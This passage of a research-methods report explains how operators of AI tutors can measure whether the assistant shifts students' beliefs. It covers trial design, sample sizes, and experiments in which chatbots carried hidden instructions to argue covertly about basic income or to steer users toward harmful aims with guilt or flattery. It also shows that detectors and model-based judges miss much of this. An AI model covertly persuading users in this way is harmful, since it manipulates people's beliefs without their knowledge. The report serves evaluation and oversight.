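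The comparison group can chat with the same AI about an unrelated subject. Velez and colleagues had theirs discuss impressions of autumn, and *DeliberationBench* used travel. This design isolates the effect of a lesson on political opinions well, but it is poorly suited to studying trust in AI, since any change that comes from using a chatbot will occur in both groups and cancel out.

Few operators have the resources to run all four groups. The most useful pair for a tutor is usually a static text and an unrelated lesson from the same assistant, because together they show how much of a belief shift comes from the subject and how much the tutor adds. An operator choosing which version to release also needs a group for each version.

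### Measuring beliefs without revealing the aim

Students who realise that a study is about political influence may give the answers they think the researchers want, or resist the tutor to prove their independence. They may also read the lesson more suspiciously than they would at home.

The operator can reduce this problem by asking about side beliefs a week or more before the lesson, in a survey that also covers unrelated topics. The delay makes students less likely to remember their earlier ratings and repeat them for consistency. The consent form can truthfully say that the study concerns learning and will include questions about social issues, without saying which answers matter most. An ethics committee should approve the omission. The operator should not give a false purpose when a general description is enough.

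*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) used a similar approach with Republicans and Democrats. Participants rated their knowledge of two obscure political topics and gave their opinions on them, learned more by messaging a chatbot in their own words, and then answered the same questions again. The researchers did not tell them that some of the chatbots were biased. This design comes close to what a tutor's operator needs because it measures both learning and opinion, but a test taken without the chatbot would measure learning better than a self-rating.

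Asking students about strikes in advance can make them notice political content in the lesson. The operator can test for this by leaving those questions out of the first survey for a random quarter of each group. If the tutor appears to shift opinions only among students who answered them in the first survey, that survey has probably changed the result.

At the end of the study, the operator should ask students, "What do you think we were trying to find out?" It should report how many students in each group guessed correctly, but keep them all in the main analysis. Students with a slanted tutor are more likely to guess that the study is about slant, so removing those who guessed correctly would make the groups no longer comparable.

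The operator should likewise analyse every student in their randomly assigned group, even those who skipped the lesson. To help the groups start out more alike, it can sort students into sets of four with similar opinions, then randomly assign one student from each set to each of four groups.

### Following up and debriefing

A change in belief matters less if it fades by the next morning than if it lasts until the exam or the next election. In an experiment within their larger trial, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced or a favourable view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD at first and by 0.10 SD three weeks later. Since learning also fades, the operator should measure learning and belief change at the same follow-up. Comparing a test taken a month after the lesson with an opinion recorded minutes after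 it would make the belief change look too large relative to the learning.

Some participants will not return for the follow-up, which can bias the comparison between groups. Paying for it separately can help, and the operator should publish each group's dropout rate.

The debriefing should explain what differed between the groups, why the study included questions about strikes, and what the tutor's account left out. Google DeepMind's participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it, which is more reliable than a page people can click past. A tutor's operator could also show students their ratings from before and after, ask whether they stand by the change, and let them withdraw their data.

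Debriefing participants before a later measurement can spoil it by undoing the influence under study, but postponing the debriefing may leave people with a distorted view for weeks. A month's delay is easier to defend when the trial tests an ordinary history tutor than when researchers have told a chatbot to frighten people about their health. Google DeepMind debriefed participants in the same session, which protected them but prevented the researchers from measuring how long the effects would have lasted.

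### Why absolute belief shift misleads

Even if a tutor has no influence on what students think about strikes, their ratings will vary between surveys. If these changes average zero, follow a bell curve and have an SD of 22 points on a 100-point scale, their average size regardless of direction is

mean absolute shift = 22 × √(2/π) ≈ 17.6 points.

Students' ratings moved by nearly 18 points on average after they used the tutor, but all of that movement is noise. An operator could still truthfully report the figure, and a reader would reasonably conclude from it that the tutor was very influential.

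The absolute shift also barely responds to real influence. If the tutor raises every student's approval of strikes by 4 points on top of the noise, the signed average goes from 0 to 4, but the absolute average rises only from 17.6 to 17.8.

The absolute average can still help detect polarisation, which the signed average hides. If a sycophantic tutor pushes half the students up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the absolute average rises to 19.3, nearly 2 points above the control group's.

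A more direct test for sycophancy is to count a change as positive when the student's original opinion becomes stronger. This also needs a control group, because people who happen to give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a more moderate one later, which could otherwise hide the sycophancy.

The best main measure of influence in one direction is the signed difference in average opinion between groups. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this measure in experiments where models argued for one of 707 positions on political and social issues. It compared participants' average opinion after the conversation with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

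Google DeepMind was looking for large effects from deliberate persuasion, so cut-offs such as "changed sides" suited its work. An operator trying to detect a slight slant in a tutor should keep the full ratings and compare their averages.

### How many participants the trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is

n = 15.7 × (1 − ρ²) / d²,

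where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in SD, and ρ is the correlation between ratings before and after. The 15.7 comes from two common choices, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size d. It equals 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to those choices.

| Effect to detect | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
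|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 SD, the learning gain in Contractor and Reyes's trial | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.14 SD, the shift in opinion after reading AI summaries of the strike | 800 | 410 | 150 |
| 0.034 SD, the shift after eight weeks of covert persuasion | 13,600 | 6,900 | 2,600 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the required sample size. For this reason, operators cannot simply add an opinion question to an ordinary trial of learning. With 200 students per group and no opinion ratings from before the trial, a trial would detect a 0.14 SD shift in opinion only about 29 percent of the time. The operator could easily find a clear learning gain, see no significant change in opinion and wrongly announce that the tutor was neutral.

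Good measurement can reduce the number of participants a trial needs by thousands. If students' earlier ratings predict their later ones well, the analysis can remove much of the ordinary variation between students, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Averaging several questions about the same opinion usually raises ρ, the correlation between earlier and later ratings, because random errors partly cancel. Velez and colleagues used a three-question scale with 2,566 people, and their estimate of 0.034 SD had a standard error of 0.018. That precision implies a ρ of about 0.9, or an equally good prediction from the earlier ratings and other information combined.

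To get the full gain in precision, the analyst has to use the earlier rating as a predictor in a regression. Subtracting it from the later rating replaces 1 − ρ² with 2(1 − ρ), which is larger. If ρ is below 0.5, subtraction is less precise than ignoring the earlier ratings.

The same formula applies to Google DeepMind's release test, which had 610 participants. Without adjusting for earlier ratings, and even with participants split evenly between two models, the difference would have to be about 0.23 SD for a trial of that size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant difference between the two Gemini models therefore does not rule out a modest increase in influence.

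### Testing many beliefs at once

An operator that tracks 12 unrelated side beliefs and tests each at the 5 percent level has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the tutor influences none of them. It might then spend months correcting a slant that does not exist. If one belief does appear to change, an operator that wants good news may be tempted to highlight the 11 that didn't.

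Choosing one main side belief in advance deals with most of the problem. For the other beliefs, the operator can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, as Google DeepMind did. It ranks the results from the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) to the largest. With 12 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/12, the next with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on. It then finds the last p-value below its limit and counts that result and all those ranked before it as findings. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5 percent. An operator could treat each finding as a reason to run another trial.

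If the operator wants to show that a tutor is safe and requires it to pass a test on every belief before release, adding beliefs makes it harder for a slanted tutor to pass by luck, so the operator doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. But a harmless tutor also becomes more likely to fail. A harmless tutor with an 80 percent chance of passing each of three independent tests has only about a 51 percent chance of passing all three, so the operator will need a larger sample.

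### An example trial for the history tutor

All the figures in this example are invented. An operator's tutor teaches the Seattle strike well but usually opens with the workers' grievances. The operator has written a revised version that presents the dispute from both sides and points out where historians disagree, and now wants to know whether to release it.

It recruits 2,800 adult learners and surveys them on a range of social issues, including four questions about present-day strikes, whose answers it averages into a score from 0 to 100. Ten days later, it randomly assigns 700 people to each of four groups. One group studies with the current tutor and another with the revised tutor. A third reads a chapter that historians with opposing views have approved, and the fourth has a lesson on volcanoes from the same assistant. Every session lasts 40 minutes. A month later, everyone takes an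 unaided test on the strike, answers the survey again, guesses what the study was about, and then receives a debriefing.

The operator decides in advance to accept a difference of less than 2.5 points from the chapter. A 2.5-point difference would result if one student in ten moved 25 points and nobody else moved. With an SD of 25 points, it equals 0.10 SD. To show that a difference lies within a margin of m SDs, the trial needs about 17.1 × (1 − ρ²)/m² people per group, assuming that the true difference is zero. If ρ is 0.8, the trial needs 616 people per group, so 12 percent of the 700 can drop out.

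| Group | Test score | Gain over chapter (95 percent interval) | Change in approval of strikes | Difference from chapter (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tutor | 68 | 8.0 (6.2 to 9.8) | +6.0 | 4.0 (2.6 to 5.4) |
| Revised tutor | 67 | 7.0 (5.2 to 8.8) | +2.5 | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| Chapter | 60 | | +2.0 | |
| Volcano lesson | 45 | −15.0 (−16.8 to −13.2) | +0.5 | −1.5 (−2.9 to −0.1) |

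Students who read the chapter became slightly more favourable to strikes than students who learned about volcanoes. Some of the shift therefore probably comes from learning about this strike, though the chapter itself may be slanted. The current tutor added another 4 points.

The operator's decision rule, which it published before the trial, has four parts:

1. It will release a tutor only if the whole interval for the learning gain is above 2 points.
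2. If a tutor meets that condition and the whole interval for approval of strikes lies between −2.5 and 2.5, the operator will release it.
3. If the estimated shift exceeds 5 points in either direction, the operator will not release the tutor, however much students learn.
4. In all other cases, it will release the tutor only if no other version keeps at least 80 percent of the learning gain with a smaller shift, and if at least three quarters of students stand by their change of opinion after the debriefing.

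The current tutor passes the learning test but falls under the fourth part. The revised tutor keeps 7 of the current tutor's 8 points of learning gain, or 88 percent, and meets the conditions for release on its own. The operator should therefore replace the current tutor with the revised one. Students may learn slightly less as a result. The current tutor's gain is 1 point larger, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 points smaller to 2.8 points larger.

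The rule above accepts a moderate shift in opinion only when the operator has found no better version and students endorse the change. A simpler rule would subtract the shift in opinion from the learning gain and release the tutor with the higher score, but it would let a tutor that taught extremely well be as partisan as its operator liked. Students who asked for help with an exam never agreed to have their opinions shifted in exchange for better teaching, and the experiments on AI summaries suggest that this exchange may be unnecessary.

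The cut-offs of 2.5 and 5 points are still judgements, and another operator could defend different ones. A tutor with millions of students might need a stricter limit than one used in a single college.

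## Estimating influence in everyday use over weeks

In the invented trial of the history tutor, 1,400 learners had a 40-minute session on the Seattle strike because the operator assigned it. After release, some students will ask only about other periods, and others will ask a single question the night before an exam. The trial estimates how far a full lesson moves opinions, but it cannot show how many students will have such a lesson or how often. The tutor's influence in ordinary use also depends on both of these.

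### Exposure and effect per exposure

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: people must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots*, apply this idea to AI. In its simplest form,

average effect on all users = share of users exposed × average effect on those exposed.

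If a lesson shifts opinions by 0.20 SD but reaches only one student in ten, the average shift across all students is 0.02 SD. A trial that assigned the lesson to everyone would measure a shift of 0.20 SD, and an operator who took that figure as the product's effect would overstate the effect tenfold.

Chen and colleagues found that getting people to talk with a chatbot can be much harder than changing their opinions once they do. In a survey experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot that argued for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition shifted opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, about as much as a video of a teacher making the same case. The researchers then advertised on Meta, offering people a dollar to talk with the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, fewer than 1 percent wrote at least two messages.

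They also asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median guess was 14 percent, but guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent. An operator therefore can't use a standard discount to convert a trial result into a real-world estimate, and it has to measure exposure in its own product.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument about basic income

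Velez and colleagues measured exposure and its effect in the same people. They built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and included web search and voice chat. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the platform by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The other 1,738 had the ordinary assistant. At the end, 632 of the people with the ordinary assistant had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Participants earned $4 for each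 week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The hidden instruction was for the model to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because everyday conversations about money provide many chances to mention it.

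| | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued (95 percent interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in an imagined vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation that raised it | 54 words | 212 words |
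| Increase in users' sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Increase in users' sense that it was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The eight-week effect was barely statistically significant in a test planned in advance to look for a shift in only one direction. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

Many participants in the covert group never saw the assistant mention UBI. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. They estimate that reaching 60 percent would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks. Overall, the assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

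Some mentions did not argue for the intended side. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who saw at least one argument for that side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this increase gives an estimated effect of 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136, for people who saw such an argument because of the instruction. The calculation assumes that the instruction influenced people only through those arguments.

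If low exposure explained all of the roughly tenfold gap between the two treatments, the people who encountered an argument would have moved by about 0.36 SD. They moved by 0.068 SD, so low exposure accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect of each exposure accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

One reason may be that the remarks were short and came in the middle of a conversation about something else. Repeating them did not seem to make them more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered 2.4 times as many arguments as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further.

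Another possible reason is timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but someone might have read a covert remark weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of exposure was 0.14 SD. That fits with an effect that fades quickly, but the comparison is weak evidence because those people used the platform differently from the others.

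The covert group was also 0.11 SD less willing than the ordinary group to keep using the platform or recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues argue that companies risk losing users if they try to persuade them covertly. However, the covert group trusted the platform about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, so an operator that watched only its usage figures would probably not have noticed a problem. Participants were paid to use the platform, so the trial cannot show how many would otherwise have left.

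### The side experiment closest to a lesson

During the four weeks of familiarisation, Velez and colleagues ran the social media experiment mentioned earlier. They randomly assigned 4,423 participants to a one-sided or a balanced assistant and paid them to discuss the subject. They instructed the one-sided assistant to present the benefits for mental health, not to volunteer any harms, and to word its web searches to find favourable research.

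The initial shift on a five-question index was 0.168 SD (interval 0.095 to 0.240), and it fell to 0.101 SD three weeks later. It was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in most later surveys and 0.03 SD by nine weeks, which chance could easily explain. The researchers did not preregister this experiment, and between a third and half of the participants missed each survey.

The answers to individual questions are especially relevant to tutors because the assistant mainly distorted people's view of the evidence. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 SD and was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks after the first survey. Agreement that too much social media harms young people's mental health fell by 0.18 SD, but support for banning under-16s from social media did not change detectably.

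These are target beliefs for a student who asks what research has found about social media. An operator that surveyed students only about policy would have missed most of the damage. Asking students what researchers agree on, and marking their answers against a fair summary of the literature, would have revealed it.

Tutoring in a contested subject probably resembles this experiment more than the eight-week one, although neither involved a tutor. Every student discusses the topic because it is on the syllabus, the tutor supplies many of the facts, and any slant influences students through the tutor's choice of facts over a whole conversation. A mathematics tutor that slips a remark about low wages into a word problem is closer to the eight-week experiment.

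A history tutor could influence students' opinions far more than an algebra tutor. If one algebra student in 50 meets a political remark and each of those students shifts by 0.068 SD, the average shift across all algebra students is 0.0014 SD. If every history student has a lesson with an effect of 0.168 SD, the average shift is more than a hundred times larger. Without earlier opinion ratings to improve precision, a trial would need about 8 million students per group to detect the algebra tutor's effect, so its operator would do better to count the remarks and remove their cause.

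The comparison with a history tutor is loose. The researchers made the social media assistant one-sided on purpose, and a history tutor may have a milder slant. Its students also hear from teachers and read textbooks, which could correct the slant or reinforce it. Over a term, weekly lessons might renew the shift before it fades, or the first lesson might cause nearly all of it. None of these experiments followed people through repeated lessons on one subject.

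For a coach, exposure depends on the belief. A sleep coach may go months without mentioning politics, but nearly every conversation touches on what users think of their own willpower and how much they need the coach. The low exposure in the UBI experiment doesn't imply low exposure for those beliefs. During the first four weeks, before the UBI instruction began, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, faster than trust in AI generally did. There was no comparison group, but the rise is a reason to measure trust in the assistant even when it never discusses politics.

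### What makes a conversation persuasive

The best evidence on why some AI conversations persuade more than others comes from experiments with 76,977 British adults. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues. On a 100-point scale, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by about 3 to 3.6 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

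Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts, and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise attributes AI's advantage over expert human persuaders mainly to how much information it can supply, and how fast.

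A good tutor also supplies many facts in a sustained conversation. These models had instructions to take a side, so the results do not mean that every detailed lesson will shift opinions by ten points. A lesson with strong evidence for both sides can push opinions in both directions. But if the selection of facts is slanted, more detail may strengthen the slant while making the lesson look more thorough.

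Models also made more errors when they gave more facts. When told to rely on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have made it more persuasive, because telling another model to invent facts did not make that model more persuasive. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but a designer who asks for lessons with more facts should still check whether accuracy falls.

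The AI Trials Observatory, a continuing review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, covers randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite its November 2026 release for an average effect of 0.45 SD across nine trials in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. This is more than 13 times the eight-week effect, but it measures a different kind of change. People in those trials became less convinced of conspiracy theories, which for a tutor is closer to correcting a misconception the student has raised than to shifting a side belief.

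Such effects usually shrink with time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' study, 57 percent remained after five weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at similar rates, between 0.13 and 0.20 SD would remain after about a month, still several times the effect of the covert remarks. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second follow-up because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

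Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will keep up long, demanding political discussions with AI outside a paid survey. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be difficult. This is a good reason to expect little political influence from an ordinary chatbot, but it is much less reassuring for a history tutor, because students come to the tutor for long, demanding discussions and their exam gives them a reason to continue.

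### Why the eight-week figure could be too high or too low

Covert persuasion was probably easier than usual in the UBI experiment because participants earned money for using the platform, the topic suited many conversations, and the researchers added features to create more openings. Opinions on a familiar and divisive issue such as abortion would probably have moved less.

Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. They had used the assistant for only a month before the covert remarks began, while a student may rely on a tutor for years.

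The experiment also provides little evidence about latent bias, such as the slant in AI summaries of the Seattle strike. An assistant can act on a covert instruction only when the conversation gives it an opportunity, and doing so can produce an odd remark that users notice. Latent bias can affect every answer on a subject, and users who have never seen the assistant answer differently have nothing to compare those answers with.

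The direction of the influence also matters. The covert assistants pushed supporters of UBI one way and opponents the other, so the shifts would partly cancel across the population, whereas a latent slant may push nearly everyone the same way. If a tutor with a million students raised support for a policy by one percentage point, the policy would gain 10,000 supporters, although no single student's change would seem remarkable. Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

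### Counting how often a topic comes up

Tests before release do not fully predict what happens afterwards. Velez and colleagues adjusted their hidden instructions until the pro-UBI and anti-UBI versions raised the subject at similar rates (30 and 23 percent of 100 replayed conversations). In the first week of real use, 29 percent of people with the pro-UBI version had encountered UBI, compared with 16 percent of people with the anti-UBI version. Operators therefore need to keep measuring after release, starting with how often each contested topic arises.

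The count should include users as well as conversations. In the UBI experiment, 3.4 percent of conversations reached 60 percent of people, because each person had about 65 conversations. An operator that saw only the first figure might dismiss the topic as rare. The count should also record whether the user or the assistant raised the subject, and roughly how much the assistant wrote about it.

Some topics come up far more often than others. On Velez and colleagues' platform, abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 percent and economic problems in 1.8 percent. They also cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that people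 sought more political information near elections, so a count made months before an election may be too low for the weeks just before it.

Staff can count topics without reading private messages. In Anthropic's system, Claude answers set questions about each conversation, and software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR use the system to study samples of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and published the combined results.

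This protection works less well for a small operator. If four pupils at one school ask a tutor about leaving their religion, even a total could identify them. A higher minimum group size would protect them but also hide rare topics the operator may need to know about. Pooling results from many schools helps with both problems. As with counts of personal details, users should know about the counting and be able to refuse it. An operator should be especially careful with a coach, because a leaked message about drinking or low mood can harm the person who wrote it.

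### Surveying users repeatedly

Topic counts show exposure but not whether anyone's beliefs changed. To learn that, the operator has to ask users, perhaps with a few questions each month about the side beliefs it listed before release.

These surveys need a comparison group too, since approval of strikes might rise during a term because of a rail strike in the news. Where the course allows it, the operator can randomly choose the week in which each student studies the Seattle strike, then compare students who have had the lesson with those who have not had it yet. Students lose little, because everyone eventually gets the same lesson. However, the operator can detect only short-term effects this way, because every student has had the lesson by the end of term.

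As in a trial, dropouts and the questions themselves can distort the results. The operator can compare the early answers of students who stayed and students who dropped out, and can limit the effect of the questions by asking each student only a few at a time, chosen at random from a longer list.

Repeated surveys create a record of users' political opinions or their doubts about themselves. A school should not be able to look up what a particular pupil thinks, and the tutor should never use the answers to adapt its lessons. An outside research group can hold the individual answers and give the operator only averages. Taking part should be voluntary and have no effect on grades, but pupils may doubt this if their own teacher hands out the survey.

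### Making small randomised changes

To find out whether the tutor is shifting users' beliefs, the operator can give a small random share of users a version that differs in one respect. One version might open a lesson about a strike with the workers' grievances, and the other with the disruption to the city. A survey of both groups some weeks later can show whether the order affected their beliefs.

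Such tests need many more students when exposure is low. If everyone studies the strike and earlier opinions predict later ones fairly well, detecting a difference of 0.14 SD takes about 410 students per group. If only one student in four studies it, the average difference falls to 0.035 SD and the test needs 16 times as many students, or about 6,600 per group.

The operator can mostly avoid this problem by including only students who ask about the strike before the two versions have treated them differently. The analysis should keep these students even if they never return to the topic. The result applies only to them, so the operator has to multiply it by their share of all users to estimate the average effect across all users.

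Consent is the hardest problem here. Companies routinely test different buttons and layouts on users without asking each time, but few students would expect a test of how a lesson changes their politics. Velez and colleagues told participants before they joined that they might encounter persuasive information. An operator can ask for permission in similarly general terms when people sign up, give the standard version to anyone who refuses, and explain each test afterward. For children, the operator also needs a parent's agreement.

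Even with permission, an operator should test only versions it believes are fair. It may compare two reasonable ways to open a lesson, but it should not give paying students a deliberately one-sided tutor to see how far their views move. Someone outside the product team should approve each test, perhaps using *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which also serves as a review checklist for internal governance bodies. As in the trial before release, the operator should set its decision rule in advance, including how large a shift in views will lead it to withdraw a version.

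## Checking conversation transcripts for undue influence

Comparing two ways to open a strike lesson takes hundreds of students and several weeks, and an operator may change its model or system prompt before the comparison is finished. Software can check thousands of conversations overnight, so operators would like to use it to judge whether an assistant unduly influences people.

Checking transcripts for undue influence involves three separate jobs, and a program that does one well may be no help with the others. The first is spotting manipulative wording, such as "After all our work together, you're giving up?" The second is predicting belief change, which means estimating from a transcript how far a user moved on a belief such as "I cannot cope without this coach". The third is detecting a slant, which requires comparing many conversations. If a tutor opens 60 percent of its lessons on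 strikes with the workers' grievances, it may be favouring one side, even though each of those lessons looks normal on its own.

### The PUPPET experiment

Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University tested the first two jobs against people's own ratings of their beliefs. Their project, PUPPET, consists of a taxonomy of manipulation and a set of 1,035 conversations. The taxonomy is based on three features: how well the influence is hidden, whether it exploits weaknesses through emotion, social pressure or limited attention, and how closely it is tailored to the user. Influence can count as manipulation without having all three.

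The participants were adults in the US and the UK. Each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?" or "Do mental health apps actually help people?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the question about apps, the statement was that paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices. Participants then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. They had not asked the chatbot to change these beliefs, so most were side beliefs.

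The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the chatbot. Two had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user depend on AI; two had a prosocial hidden aim, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping; and two had no hidden aim. Only one chatbot in each pair tailored its replies to the user's answers to a long questionnaire.

Beliefs moved significantly further towards the hidden aim when it was harmful than when it was prosocial. A harmful aim also roughly doubled the odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief. One possible reason is that many people already agreed with the prosocial position and had less room to move. Tailoring made no significant difference with either kind of aim.

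Two chatbots without a hidden aim were told to give balanced pros and cons and let the user decide. The tailored one shifted beliefs by an average of −0.5 points (95 percent interval −4.0 to 3.0) and the generic one by 3.5 points (0.3 to 6.6). The generic chatbot's result is fragile because it was not significant on another standard test.

The prosocial conditions cannot fully provide the analysis of well-meaning assistants that the newsletter commentary *Measuring Models' Manipulation* called for. Their prompts differed from the harmful ones only in their aim, so they also told the model to steer people and keep them from noticing. In each turn, the software also offered the model three tactics, such as guilt, flattery or fear of missing out, which it could use or decline. No condition resembled a sleep coach that openly helps someone keep to their chosen bedtime without such tactics.

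### Manipulative wording says little about belief change

Shen and colleagues ran four existing detectors of manipulation and persuasion on the transcripts, including some built for other material, such as film dialogue and court transcripts. They then correlated each detector's output with the size of the person's belief shift in either direction. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The best detector reached 0.137, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the size of people's belief shifts.

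Some of this failure probably comes from the choice of target. Absolute shifts include random changes in people's answers, as the calculation for the strike survey showed. With the tailored chatbot that had no hidden aim, the average shift was close to zero, but individual shifts had an SD of 23 points, about the same as in the whole sample. Even a detector that found every manipulative sentence could have failed to predict most of that movement.

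A conversation's wording can be a poor guide to its influence on the user, as it was in Google DeepMind's policy trials. A user may recognise a guilt trip and dismiss it, but be swayed by a one-sided selection of facts in which no single sentence looks suspicious.

A wording detector is still useful for catching unfair treatment, such as a coach shaming a user, whether or not any belief rating moved.

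Detectors also need precise questions, because even trained people disagree when asked about manipulation in general. When two annotators rated 17 of the PUPPET conversations on a five-point scale, they gave the same score for manipulation only 35 percent of the time, but agreed 76 percent of the time on how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden aim. A language model with the same instructions gave the chatbots with hidden aims an average of 2.2 out of 5 for pursuing them, while the human scores averaged 4.5. An operator that investigated only conversations the model scored 3 or higher could have missed many in which the chatbot had a hidden aim.

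*AI Watchdog* (2026), which tests software that warns users about manipulative design in chats, gives an example of a narrower question. It defines brand bias as an obvious imbalance, such as several sentences about one option and a single sentence about the other. Two people checked 13 messages that the researchers had scripted to fit this definition, and one confirmed 11 of them while the other confirmed 12. The sample is tiny, but the definition covers the kind of omission that sold sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

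### Predicting how far a belief moved

Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript, the belief statement and the person's first rating. The last row of the table is a calculation from the paper's figures, added for comparison.

| Predictor | Correlation with actual shift | Root-mean-square error | Average error | Average predicted shift (actual 3.3) |
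|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 points | 14.3 points | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| "No change" for everyone | none | 22.6 | 15.7 | 0 |

The root-mean-square error weights large errors more heavily. *Measuring Models' Manipulation* gives lower correlations, 0.436 for GPT-4o and 0.362 for DeepSeek, because it reports the paper's rank correlations. It also reports 3.3 points as the median shift, but that is the mean. The median was close to zero.

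The correlations are much higher than the detectors' 0.137, though the comparison is not quite fair because the predictions were compared with signed shifts. The predictions also look better when judged by correlation than by error. Predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, and only GPT-4o clearly did better than that.

Some of the correlation may not come from the conversation. A person who starts at 95 can hardly move up, so a model can guess the change reasonably well from the first rating alone. Before trusting a predictor, an operator should compare it with a simple formula that uses only that rating. Everyday conversations usually have no first rating, so the predictor's accuracy may fall.

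Telling the models about the user's personality and background did not consistently improve their predictions. The models did worst on conversations in which a chatbot with a prosocial aim tailored its replies to the user. This is a concern for coaching, because an AI coach with a memory also tailors well-meant advice to one person. All four models are old, and newer ones may predict better. An operator can check this by giving a newer model the transcripts from its own trial and comparing the predictions with the ratings from that trial.

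### What a correlation of 0.46 allows

The predictions account for about 21 percent of the variation (the correlation squared, or 0.46²). The remaining 79 percent makes individual predictions nearly useless. If the errors follow a bell curve with an SD of 20 points, a predicted rise of 10 points is compatible with a change between a fall of 29 and a rise of 49.

Averages over many people are more useful because individual errors mostly cancel, but a predictor's consistent bias remains. An operator relying on Llama would have concluded that the chatbots shifted beliefs almost twice as far as they did, while one relying on GPT-4o would have underestimated the shift by about 40 percent.

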